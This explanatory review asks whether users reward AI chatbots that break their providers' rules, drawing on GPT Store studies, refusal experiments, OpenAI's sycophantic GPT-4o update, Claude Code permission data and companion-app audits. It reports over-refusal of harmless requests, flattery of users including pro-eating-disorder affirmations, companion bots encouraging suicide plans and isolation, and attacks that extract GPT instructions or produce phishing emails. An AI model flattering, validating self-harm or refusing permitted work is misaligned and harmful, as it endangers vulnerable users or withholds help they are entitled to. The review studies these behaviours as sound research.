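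The tool's success is good evidence that a product can openly offer something forbidden, attract a large audience and rank near the top of a major category, but it does little to show that offering something forbidden usually helps. Many of the other fraud GPTs, including the 97 from a single builder, promised the same service, and most of them cannot have had many users. The forbidden service alone therefore doesn't explain why this tool did so much better than the others.

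Scripts can inflate chat counts, which is another reason to doubt any single large one. Su and colleagues suspected this of Scientific Calculator, a GPT that went from no chats to 25,000 on March 15, 2024, while gaining fewer than 50 reviews. Nobody has reported anything similar about the detector-evasion tool, but its chat count alone cannot rule out inflation.

The typical rule-breaking GPT may have had slightly more use than the typical compliant one, although comparing averages gives a different result. Shen and colleagues found that 89.4% of normal GPTs had 100 chats or fewer, and they describe misused GPTs as less concentrated at this low level. One likely reason is that the store contains hundreds of thousands of abandoned experiments with no clear purpose. A GPT needs a recognisable purpose before anyone can classify it as misused, and a clear purpose of any kind probably attracts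 users.

Some rule-breaking GPTs also attract users who are not looking for anything forbidden. One builder made 80 GPTs with names such as "Professional Coder" and "Logo Creator", all linking to a website that security firms had labelled as malware. Together they had 139,435 chats, or about 1,740 each. That is nearly five times the average for GPTs that advertised misuse, but the users presumably wanted help with ordinary tasks such as coding and logo design.

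### Reviews and ratings

Shen's team also compared feedback on misused and normal GPTs from the same collection, which avoids the problem with dates. The misused ones had fewer reviews and lower ratings on average.

The shortage of reviews for misused GPTs adds little to the evidence on use, because the simplest explanation is that fewer people use them. In a sample of the most used GPTs from each store category, Su and colleagues found that GPTs with more chats also tended to have more ratings, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.71 depending on the category. Users might also be less willing to review a chatbot that helps them cheat, but Shen and colleagues have no data on that.

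Su's team found almost no correlation between a GPT's average rating and its number of chats (−0.15 to 0.07). Ratings are therefore separate evidence from usage, and a low rating doesn't mean that few people want the product. In the 2025 data, image-generation GPTs had the lowest average rating of any category, 3.50 out of 5, but also the most chats per GPT, about 2,360.

Among the misused GPTs, pornography (3.66) and privacy violation (3.86), which covers tools for finding personal data, had the lowest scores. Shen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's safeguards may be stricter in these two areas, so users get more refusals and rate the GPTs lower. If so, the low scores reflect unmet demand for rule-breaking rather than a dislike of it.

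The researchers' own measurements only partly support the idea. They clicked the opening lines of 1,314 misused GPTs and recorded how often the chatbot answered. Among GPTs that used no tools, the answer rate was 58% for privacy violation, which fits the idea. But it was 78% for pornography, about the same as for illegal activity and well above the 59% for fraud, and neither illegal activity nor fraud was among the two lowest-scoring categories. Opening lines are an imperfect test, because a chatbot may answer a mild opening and then refuse an explicit request.

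Rule-breaking GPTs could still lose some users because of their lower ratings. In a survey of 41 GPT Store users by Su and colleagues, 31 agreed that ratings influenced which GPT they chose, and 35 said the same of the number of conversations. The survey is small and self-reported, but it suggests that an average rating of 3.66 is a mild disadvantage against rivals rated 4.3.

### Popular and obscure GPTs

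Ogundoyin and colleagues compared GPTs by popularity, but they measured how easily each GPT could be manipulated. They tried seven kinds of attack, including requests for phishing emails and attempts to extract the builder's instructions. The study covers 14,904 GPTs, but its category figures add up to only about 4,650 tested GPTs. It tested only 200 GPTs from the "Other" category and 200 with no category, although both groups are large.

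The team ranked the GPTs by a score that combined the number of chats, average rating, number of reviews and total stars. It then divided each category into the top 35%, the middle 30% and the bottom 35%. The score is harder to inflate with automated chats than a plain chat count. It also mixes use with approval, and more than half of its weight comes from reviews and stars.

The less popular GPTs were somewhat easier to manipulate. Depending on the attack and category, success rates were:

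| Popularity | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Top 35% | 0.63% | 99.25% |
| Middle 30% | 2.11% | 99.13% |
| Bottom 35% | 1.87% | 98.19% |

The ranges overlap almost completely. Requests for phishing emails worked on more than 90% of GPTs at every level of popularity. The conclusion that GPTs with low or middling popularity are weaker is based on comparisons within particular attacks and categories, and the team does not report testing whether those differences could be due to chance.

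The most popular tier of GPTs was not the most vulnerable, which suggests that users did not favor the GPTs that were easiest to trick into giving forbidden answers. But vulnerability is only a rough proxy for rule-breaking, because most users never try to trick a chatbot. A tutoring GPT might yield to a clever attack yet never write a student's essay in ordinary use. Popular GPTs may also have more professional builders, who have the resources to add protective instructions.

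In the newest measurement, by contrast, more heavily used GPTs were flagged more often for policy conflicts. For *Do No Harm?* (2026), Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood collected 6,233 medical GPTs from the store in January 2026 and examined 1,500 of them. An automated system scored their names, descriptions and opening lines for conflicts with OpenAI's policies. It flagged 54.3% of the 1,000 most used, 48.0% of 250 drawn at random from the middle and 33.6% of the 250 least used. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap of more than 20 percentage points between the most and least used groups in samples of this size.

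This result deserves some weight because it holds the topic roughly constant, unlike Rodriguez's pooled tests. It also fits a simple account of demand. Somebody worried about a lump would probably rather open a GPT called "Instant Diagnosis AI", the researchers' example of a name that implies false authority, than one offering general health information.

Still, the scores describe what a GPT offers, and the team did not check whether the flagged GPTs gave forbidden advice. Builders of successful GPTs may also write longer descriptions and add more opening lines, which gives the system more text to flag. The bottom tier is especially different from the others because its 250 GPTs must all have had fewer than ten chats, as did more than a quarter of all the medical GPTs, and many may consist of little more than a name and a sentence.

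The "top 1,000" medical GPTs include about a hundred with 100 chats or fewer, since only 899 had 200 or more. The gradient mainly separates GPTs with some users from those with almost none.

In the same study, the team asked each GPT a clinical question five times and scored the answers for accuracy. Among the top 1,000, accuracy had practically no correlation with the number of chats (−0.03). Patients don't seem to favour the more accurate GPTs, perhaps because they can't tell which ones those are, though they might be drawn to a confident promise.

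### Why estimates run from 0.3% to 58.7%

Researchers disagree wildly about how common rule-breaking GPTs are, mostly because they were counting different things.

| Study | GPTs examined | Basis for judgement | Share breaking the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 755,297 from across the store | Advertised purpose | 0.3% |
| Su and colleagues, 2024 | 1,000, chosen partly for features such as code execution | Manual analysis | 0.8% |
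| Su and colleagues, 2025 | 722,349 from across the store | A language model, with sample checks by hand | About 1.1% |
| Ogundoyin and colleagues, 2026 | 1,500 medical GPTs | Name, description and opening lines | 49.8% |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | 782 found by keyword | Answers to five requests | 58.7% |

The medical study judged GPTs by what they advertise, much as Shen's team did, but still flagged about half. The difference between judging offers and judging behaviour therefore can't fully explain why the studies' results vary. These two studies got different results because they chose different topics and rules. Shen's team left out health advice because OpenAI's guidance on it had become unclear. If only 33.6% of the 6,233 medical GPTs broke the rules, the rate in the least used tier, that would be about 2,100, more rule-breaking GPTs than Shen's team found in the entire store.

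The results also depend on how strictly each study identifies rule-breaking GPTs. Shen and colleagues kept only the GPTs that both human checkers judged to be misused, which cut 3,166 suspects to 2,051. The medical study set its cut-off with a clustering algorithm, which divides scores into groups even when there is no natural gap between them, so its 49.8% figure depends heavily on where the cut-off fell.

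The 1.1% estimate probably includes some GPTs that follow the rules. It comes from 7,929 cases, of which 2,800 involve political content, and some cases may concern the same GPT. Su's team gives "democracy" and "medical treatment" as example keywords, but a compliant GPT might also mention these. The team's earlier figure of 0.8% comes from only eight GPTs, including Virtual Sweetheart.

Rodriguez's figure is high partly because the base model often failed too. A builder could publish an unmodified copy of ChatGPT under the name "Essay Helper" and probably be counted as a rule-breaker. Rodriguez and colleagues call their rates a lower bound because longer conversations might reveal more violations. That is reasonable for the GPTs they tested, but not for the store as a whole, where girlfriend and homework GPTs make up a much smaller share than in their sample.

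Rule-breaking GPTs' share of use matters more than their share of listings for judging the effect of demand. Su's 2025 totals add up to about 424 million chats with categorized GPTs. Shen's misused GPTs had 740,000 chats, equal to less than 0.2% of that total, although the dates of the two counts differ by three months. Under Rodriguez's definition, the share would be far larger, and plain ChatGPT would also count as a rule-breaking product.

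## How users respond to refusals, flattery and permission requests

People strongly prefer an answer to a refusal, and they rate a chatbot that takes their side above one that tells them they are wrong. Many users of coding agents also turn off permission prompts. These tendencies could help a rule-breaking product wherever following the rule means refusing, disagreeing or interrupting. They don't show that people want rules broken, partly because most refusals in the largest study were responses to requests that a moderation filter did not flag.

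These studies compare two answers to the same person's request. The answers differ mainly in content, so the studies control for more than GPT Store chat counts can.

### Refusals in blind comparisons

Chatbot Arena is a website where a visitor types a request, gets answers from two unnamed models, and picks the better one or declares a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, all from conversations with a single request.

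Pasch needed a classifier to find the refusals among nearly 100,000 answers. A search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" turned up about 6,700 pairs of answers, and Pasch labelled both answers by hand in 1,750 of those pairs. The labels separate ethical refusals, such as declining to explain hacking, from technical ones, such as having no access to today's gold price. Answers that include a caveat but still attempt the task have their own labels. Pasch then trained RoBERTa, a language model often used for sorting text, on most of the labelled answers. It matched the hand labels on 88% of the answers held back for testing.

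The classifier's mistakes probably make refusals appear to win slightly more often than they do. The data contain about 87,000 ordinary answers and 2,655 ethical refusals. If the classifier had mislabeled 1% of the ordinary answers as ethical refusals, those answers would make up about a third of the refusal group, and they would win far more often than real refusals do.

| Type of answer | Won | Lost | Tied | Won, leaving out ties |
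|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | 52% |
| Answer with an ethical caveat | 38% | 34% | 28% | 53% |
| Answer with a technical caveat | 30% | 39% | 31% | 43% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 26% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 14% |

Because ties lower every win rate, two equally good answers would each win only about a third of the time. The right baseline for ethical refusals' 8% win rate is therefore 36%, not 50%. Ethical refusals lost only about half of their comparisons because 41% were ties. Many of those ties were probably cases where both models refused. Against ordinary answers only, ethical refusals won 4% of the time and technical refusals won 13%.

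A model that refuses a lot might also be worse in other ways, so Pasch controlled for which two models were competing, how long their answers were and how closely the answers matched the request. An ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points, and a technical refusal by 21. The 21 points are a rough estimate of how much giving no answer lowers a model's chance of winning. The extra 16 points for ethical refusals may come from people's dislike of being judged, as Pasch suggests, although somebody asking about hacking probably differs from somebody asking about gold prices in other ways too.

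Refusals won 15% of the time on requests that OpenAI's moderation filter flagged as illicit, compared with 7% on requests it did not flag at all. Pasch concludes that users accept a refusal more readily when they can see a good reason for it.

Refusals of illegal requests may instead win more often because the other model was also more likely to refuse those requests. Suppose that an ethical refusal wins 4% of the time against an ordinary answer and 20% against another refusal, whatever the topic. If the other model refuses 20% of unflagged requests and 70% of illegal ones, ethical refusals will win about 7% and 15% of the time respectively. Those are the rates Pasch found, and they would arise here even if users were no more accepting of refusals when a request is illegal. Of the four assumed rates, only the 4% is a real figure, but Pasch's breakdown by topic doesn't separate the two kinds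 of opponent, so it can't rule this explanation out.

The wording of refusals also mattered. Ethical refusals that were one standard deviation longer had a win rate 9 points higher, and those one standard deviation more similar to the request had a win rate 1.6 points higher. Longer refusals tend to include reasons or alternatives, but length is only a rough measure of care. Attempting the task helped much more. Answers with an ethical caveat won 27% of the time against ordinary answers, nearly seven times as often as ethical refusals did.

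### What the refusal penalty leaves open

About 70% of the ethical refusals responded to requests that the moderation filter did not flag, including light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. A provider's usage policy may well allow such requests, so a vote against refusing them does not necessarily show that the user wanted the product to break a rule.

The votes are also weak evidence of whether people would leave a chatbot that refuses them. A visitor to Chatbot Arena who gets a refusal already has another answer on the screen and only has to vote for it. Someone using an ordinary chatbot would have to open a different product, perhaps pay for it, and give up their saved conversations. Rephrasing the request may be easier, but Pasch's data contain only single exchanges, so they can't show whether users do this. Visitors to a site for comparing models may also be unusually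 keen to test the models' limits.

Ethical refusals made up 2.7% of all answers. If a model refused at that rate, and each refusal lowered its chance of winning by 37 percentage points, its overall win rate would fall by about 1 percentage point. That is a small handicap for a general-purpose assistant. The handicap would be very large for a girlfriend chatbot built on a model that refuses romance, because it would refuse most of what its users ask for. The penalty is therefore likely to matter most in products whose main purpose is a forbidden activity.

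### The form of a refusal

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested different forms of refusal on 480 people in the United States, each of whom rated eight answers. Participants were given a motive to imagine for every request. Someone asking for classic jokes, for example, might imagine being a humorist compiling a coffee-table book, or a person who wanted to use the jokes against a particular group. The chatbot gave one of five responses: a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, a refusal that suggested a safer topic, a vague answer without usable details, or a full answer.

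Participants liked full answers best and flat refusals least. Vague answers, termed partial compliance, hurt people's opinions less than half as much as flat refusals did, including their stated willingness to use the chatbot again. Refusals with reasons or alternatives came in between.

The imagined motive made almost no difference to the ratings overall. Where it did matter, people playing someone with a bad motive rated refusals lower, even though refusing was then the right thing to do. This gives some support to the less flattering explanation of Pasch's result. But the participants were only playing a part, and the researchers couldn't check that they stayed in role.

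If partial compliance works, a product can follow its provider's rules and lose much less goodwill than Pasch's figures suggest. But this advantage may not last. Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as a deliberately vague answer that looks cooperative, and their participants rated it immediately after reading it. A student who asked for an essay and got three paragraphs of generalities would soon notice the vagueness and might resent it more than an honest refusal.

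Providers have made little use of partial answers as a way to refuse. The nine models tested gave them less often than other kinds of refusal. Reward models, which score answers during training, often ranked partial answers lowest.

### Whether newer models refuse less

The models in Pasch's data are several generations old. Newer ones rarely refuse ordinary requests, or even those that merely sound dangerous. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) includes results for recent models on XSTest, an older set of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). The models themselves refused 0.4% to 2.8% of these questions. But they refused 15.2% to 45.2% of the requests in FalseReject, a newer set of harmless requests designed to be harder to tell from harmful ones, and 59.7% to 98.4% of requests that really were harmful.

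These figures cover only refusals that a model wrote. Providers also run filters that stop a request before it reaches the model. In the same study's screening of 7,664 requests, a filter blocked 794 of those sent to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 790. The user gets no answer in either case, so counting only the refusals the model wrote would miss about half of the total.

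Direct comparisons mostly show that newer models refuse less than their predecessors. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested older and newer releases from four model families. The newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less, the newer Pixtral model slightly less, and the newer Qwen model slightly more. On medical questions in nine languages, *HealMed* (2026) found that GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the time and GPT-5.4 0.06%, or about 16 and 2 refusals in 3,600 answers each. GPT-4o's refusal rate was already so low that it had little room to fall.

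Newer models are less pliable than older ones in at least one respect. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), which covers 60 models, found that they hold their position against a pushy user more often. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that, between GPT-4o and GPT-5.3, OpenAI's models came to apologise less when refusing, and more often passed judgement on the request or steered the user elsewhere. If Pasch is right that people dislike being judged, the remaining refusals may annoy them at least as much as the old ones did.

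The decline weakens one reason to choose a rule-breaking product. Somebody who wanted a mildly rude joke in 2023 might have needed a less-restricted chatbot, but a mainstream one will probably write it now. The remaining differences between mainstream and less-restricted products are more likely to involve things the rules actually forbid.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

User approval can also favour conduct that breaks a provider's rules when no refusal is involved. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes an example from Bloomberg in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations about hunger. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger;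 it forges me anew."

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company scores a model's answers during training and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

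OpenAI then gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on separate groups of people. In these tests, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The results suggested that people liked the update, and OpenAI's standard automated evaluations also looked good.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and several worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly identified sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. The company gave more weight to users' approval than to the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

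The update conflicted with OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave and explicitly discourages sycophancy. Departing from the Spec is different from breaking the usage policy, so ChatGPT did not become a rule-breaking product. Still, in this case measured user approval favoured a model that broke its provider's standards.

It is less certain whether the users approved of the flattery itself. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, so people in the test may have liked those changes and tolerated the flattery. In Sober's terms, there may have been selection of flattery without selection for it. OpenAI's account gives no figures for the test and doesn't break the results down by feature.

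Approval also faded, at least among users who complained publicly. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Users may give a compliment a thumbs-up the first time but find it annoying by the twentieth. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the A/B tests look good.

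### Experiments on flattery

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, isolated flattery from other changes. They first showed that flattery is common, with eleven models from several companies endorsing users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one exchange The Decoder describes, a user asked whether it was all right to have left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human reply was that visitors should take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o praised the user's intention to clean up.

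The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people chatted for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o about a real conflict from their lives. The team randomly assigned each person a version that either supported or criticised them.

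Participants preferred the supportive version, according to a 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues that covers the live chat and one of the imagined disputes. They rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it 6% to 9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. The supportive version also left them surer that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

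Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a correlation between ratings and chats, but the experiment compared a chatbot that always sided with the user to one that always condemned them. The researchers told the critical version in the live chat to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". A balanced adviser might have done better than both, and a well-behaved commercial chatbot would presumably try to be balanced.

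People who say they would use a chatbot again also may not return to it, and no participant had more than one session. The GPT-4o episode suggests that users' feelings can change with longer use.

People may not have realised that they were choosing flattery. Participants who got the supportive chatbot described it as "objective" and "fair" about as often as those who got the critical one described theirs that way. If they thought the verdict in their favour was honest, they wanted honesty as well as support, and might trust the chatbot less once they learned that it sided with everyone. Cheng and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it. Refusals are easier to interpret because a user can see that the chatbot has refused.

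### Permission requests from coding agents

AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, can also be required to ask permission before they act. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was designed to ask before running a command or changing a file. Users can click "don't ask again" or turn the prompts off entirely. Using these options breaks no rule, because Anthropic provides them, but it does show how people treat a restriction they are free to remove.

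Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had bypassed permission prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can control much of a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. When prompts appeared, users approved 97% of them. An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the approval rate as 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

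The approval rate alone doesn't establish fatigue, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. Anthropic therefore commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and, partway through, were asked to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

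That decline looks like fatigue, but fifty harmless prompts in a row would also give someone reason to trust the next one. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers usually are. The results also call for some caution because Anthropic published the study to justify replacing the prompts.

People also become more likely to skip permission prompts as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. Anthropic attributes the gradual rise mainly to growing trust. Claude Code also became more reliable. Among Anthropic's own staff, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average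 number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

A preference for fewer limits could also explain why experienced users turn off Claude Code's approval prompts more often. The prompts were on by default, so some people may have wanted them gone from the start but taken a while to find the setting, as Anthropic acknowledges. People who dislike supervising an agent may also enjoy Claude Code more and keep using it longer, which would make them a larger share of those who reach 750 sessions even if nobody's attitude changed. Offering a random group of new users an obvious off switch in their first session could help separate these explanations. People who simply dislike prompts would use it immediately, while people who need to build trust would wait.

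Experienced users still supervise the agent. They interrupted it in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between user messages), compared with 5% for new users. This may be partly because someone who no longer approves each step can only intervene by interrupting. But people also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of the individual permission requests. They seem to want a say in what the agent does without confirming every command.

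A dislike of interruption, along with some growth in trust, explains these findings better than a general wish for fewer limits. In auto mode, which replaces the prompts, a second AI system checks each action and blocks those it judges too risky, usually without consulting the user. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers, so someone who switches to it from manual approval gets fewer interruptions but, in practice, tighter limits. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, so later usage figures will partly reflect the default rather than users' preferences.

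## Companion apps: rule-breaking that users want and rule-breaking they do not

A companion app may break a rule at its user's request, as when someone asks for sexual role-play on a service that bans it. It may also break a rule against the user's wishes, as when someone mentions a bad day at school and gets a sexual advance, an insult or encouragement to self-harm. Violations that users request may bring them back, since users strongly prefer an answer to a refusal, but unwanted ones may drive them away. Recent audits have found a great deal of harmful behaviour in companion apps, but they mostly don't separate wanted from unwanted behaviour, and none shows that breaking rules made an app popular.

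"Wanted" here means that the user wishes for it at the time, even though it may be bad for them. In one test conversation, a simulated user with an eating disorder felt guilty about eating and planned to skip food for a whole day. Replika, one of the oldest companion apps, promised to support the plan "no matter what". The reply was harmful, but it gave the user the support they were looking for.

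Researchers often count wanted and unwanted rule-breaking together. In *AICompanionBench*, Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026) labelled 2,123 Replika conversations that people had posted on Reddit. They call a conversation unsafe if the chatbot raises a harmful topic, or if the user raises it and the chatbot goes along. About 48% of the conversations involved sexual behaviour. This figure doesn't show how common unwanted advances are, because it includes sex that users asked for and because the team had filtered 43,851 snippets to find the ones that looked unsafe.

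### Two audits of harmful answers

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) tested how six chatbot products respond to someone who is thinking about suicide. A language model played six users, including teenagers and an elderly widow, each in one version with suicidal thoughts and another with an explicit plan. The team collected 960 conversations of 20 turns each. A second model, GPT-5.4, marked "red flags" in the chatbots' answers, such as describing methods, validating harmful beliefs or taking the place of human contact. One answer could receive several flags.

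Companion apps averaged 15.1 red flags per conversation, compared with 5.0 for general chatbots. The table shows the averages by product. Some of the averages are calculated from the study's other figures because the study reports them only by stage or as part of a total.

| Chatbot | Average red flags | Conversations with five or more |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 17.4 | 86.7% |
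| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 15.9 | 85.0% |
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 15.1 | 92.5% |
| Replika | 12.0 | 76.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0 | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.5 | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.1 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.4 | 10.0% |

Grok, which the team tested as an ordinary chatbot and not through its companion characters, did as badly as Replika. It produced 60% of the general chatbots' red flags, and without it their average would be about 2.7. So being sold as a companion can't fully explain the harm.

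Users who pick a bully character on Character.AI presumably want to be insulted, so some of the responses flagged for shaming might be role-play that a user would enjoy. That explains little of the overall result, because the friend and therapist characters did nearly as badly as the bully.

The exact numbers call for some caution. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the flags, but their review was separate from GPT-5.4's labelling of the conversations. GPT-5.4 also comes from the same company as GPT-5.5, one of the two chatbots that did best. Still, GPT-5.4's labelling would have to be very biased to produce a gap of 17.4 to 2.1.

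Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, covered a wider range of problems. They created nine simulated users: eight with conditions such as depression, post-traumatic stress and eating disorders, and one from the misogynistic "incel" community. On Replika, they paid for accounts in boyfriend or girlfriend mode and had each user make small talk first, so that the app wouldn't treat them as strangers. They then steered the conversations into 25 risky scenarios. Of Replika's 1,674 replies, 15.2% were harmful, compared with 35.7% of Character.AI's 1,586 replies under the same procedure. A language model made these judgements too, but it matched the researchers' labels on 86.8% of a sample of 250 Replika exchanges.

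The two audits differ on how Replika responds to suicidal users. Juneja and Lomidze found no harmful replies in their scenario about active suicidal thoughts, which seems to have contained about 32 exchanges. Liao and colleagues found an average of 18 red flags per Replika conversation when the user had a plan for suicide. The app may have changed between the studies, or it may handle a definite plan worse than a wish to die. Liao and colleagues' nine kinds of red flag also include failures that a harmful-or-not label could miss, such as playing down a problem.

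Neither audit measured demand. Juneja and Lomidze put Character.AI at 20 million monthly users and Replika at about 542,000, so the app with more harmful replies was also far more popular. But Character.AI differs from Replika in many other ways, especially in offering millions of characters made by its users, and a comparison of two apps can't separate the effect of harmful replies on popularity from the effects of those other differences.

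### Which failures broke a rule

Neither team compared the chatbots' answers with the companies' own rules, so the figures of 15.1 red flags and 35.7% measure harm rather than rule-breaking. Some of the failures very probably broke a rule, since providers commonly forbid helping someone kill themselves. In 170 of the 240 companion-app conversations about a suicide plan (71%), the chatbot gave harmful instructions, moved the user closer to acting, or glorified or normalised the act.

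Other replies were harmful without clearly breaking any rule. When a simulated user with depression was withdrawing from other people, Replika answered, "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." That reply could deepen the user's isolation, but few usage policies would forbid a chatbot from expressing too much devotion.

It is unclear whether a companion app breaks its provider's rules when it takes the place of professional care. The apps did this about twice per conversation when the user had suicidal thoughts and nearly six times when the user had a plan. A policy like OpenAI's, which restricts tailored advice that requires a licence, might cover a chatbot that claims to be treating the user, but perhaps not one that only offers to listen. Two of the six experts disagreed with the study's definition of this behaviour.

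In sexual role-play, the replies that are harmful can differ greatly from the replies that break a provider's rules. Juneja and Lomidze judged 48.6% of Replika's replies harmful in scenarios of risky sexual role-play, but only 2.1% in scenarios about sexual consent. A service that bans all erotic role-play would forbid both, while one that permits it between adults might forbid only the risky kind. Replika has changed its rules on erotic role-play over the years, so the same reply could break them in one month and be allowed in another.

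Risky sexual role-play accounted for more than a quarter of Replika's harmful replies, judging by the scenario figures. In these scenes, Replika often caused harm by continuing something the user had started. More generally, 91% of Replika's replies supported or echoed the user, and only 1.4% refused or set a limit. When a simulated user said they intended to do something risky and Replika was supportive, its reply was harmful 72% of the time.

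The simulated users in this audit wanted much of the harmful behaviour, at least in the sense that they were looking for agreement and the chatbot gave it to them. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people preferred a chatbot that took their side, which makes it plausible that this behaviour also retains real users. Juneja and Lomidze couldn't test that, because a simulated user follows its script and can't get bored or delete the app.

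### What popular characters are like

Users build the characters on Character.AI, and anyone can chat with them. If the most popular characters offered forbidden content, that would suggest demand for it. Lee and Joseph (2025), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, collected just over three million characters between July 2024 and January 2025. They analysed 2.1 million English greetings, the opening messages that builders write for their characters.

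Use was extremely concentrated. The median character had 373 chats, while 1.6% of the characters had more than 80% of all chats. The ten most popular were:

| Character | Chats | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Scaramouche | 457 million | Video game villain |
| Sukuna | 333 million | Anime villain |
| Levi Ackerman | 286 million | Anime soldier |
| Alice the Bully | 259 million | Original character |
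| Ghost | 235 million | Video game soldier |
| Katsuki Bakugo | 234 million | Anime hero |
| Billionaire CEO | 215 million | Original character |
| Isekai narrator | 210 million | Narrator of fantasy adventures |
| Psychologist | 197 million | Original character |
| Itoshi Rin | 182 million | Anime footballer, cast as the user's boyfriend |

Six of the ten characters come from existing games or anime, and they have about two-thirds of the chats. None of the ten openly advertises sex. The psychologist is the most likely to conflict with a provider's rules, because it introduces itself as a professional and asks what brings the user in. Whether it breaks a rule would depend on how the provider's policy treats fictional therapists.

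Lee and Joseph linked 25.5% of all characters in the collection to a particular fictional world or celebrity using a strict method, and 53.8% using a looser one. They conclude that the "significant majority" of Character.AI appears to be "relatively benign fanfiction". That is a judgement about the site as a whole, but the strict method leaves about three-quarters of the characters unlinked to any fandom, and a character from Harry Potter can still take part in a scene that the rules forbid.

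Many of the popular themes are romantic, and some are unpleasant. The most popular kind of romance is set at school, between characters who aren't yet a couple and are usually shy and innocent. Another common kind features boyfriends and husbands who range from supportive to jealous and abusive. Two graduate students rated a sample of responses and judged the user less powerful than the other characters in 42.8% of them and more powerful in only 16.8%. People evidently enjoy playing opposite bullies and cold billionaires. Romance novels have long featured similar men, and a chatbot can play a fictional bully without breaking any rule.

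Greetings, like the opening lines of custom GPTs, show what a character offers but not how it behaves. Itoshi Rin's greeting begins with an established relationship and time together after class, but what happened in the 182 million chats that followed is unknown. Lee and Joseph say they studied how people create characters, not how they use them. Their findings make it unlikely that Character.AI grew mainly by advertising forbidden content, but users may still have come for content that the greetings did not mention.

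### Talkie

In November 2026, Apple removed the companion app Talkie from its App Store worldwide. Talkie belongs to MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, and lets people create characters and talk with them by text or voice. Prokerala's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026) describes a joint investigation by ABC News and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in the UK. Parents in Australia and the United States told the investigators they had found sexually inappropriate and verbally abusive conversations between their children and Talkie's characters. Apple acted after the investigators asked it for comment, and gave sexual content as its reason.

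Talkie had about 11 million monthly users across its app and website in October 2026, according to an outside estimate in ChinaTechNews.com's *Apple Removes AI Chatbot Talkie App Globally* (2026). Company documents the investigators saw reportedly put average use of Talkie and Xingye, its Chinese counterpart, at more than 70 minutes a day. The two apps together brought in over 60% of MiniMax's income in 2024.

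Both app stores rated Talkie 18+, according to ChinaTechNews.com, but the app's own minimum age was 14 or 16 in some countries, and users only had to state their age. Thousands of children reportedly used it. Cedar News' *AI companion app blocked in Australia after ABC investigation* (2026) reported that Talkie also blocked web users in Australia and the UK days after Apple's decision. The app was still available on Google Play on November 24, where it had more than 50 million downloads.

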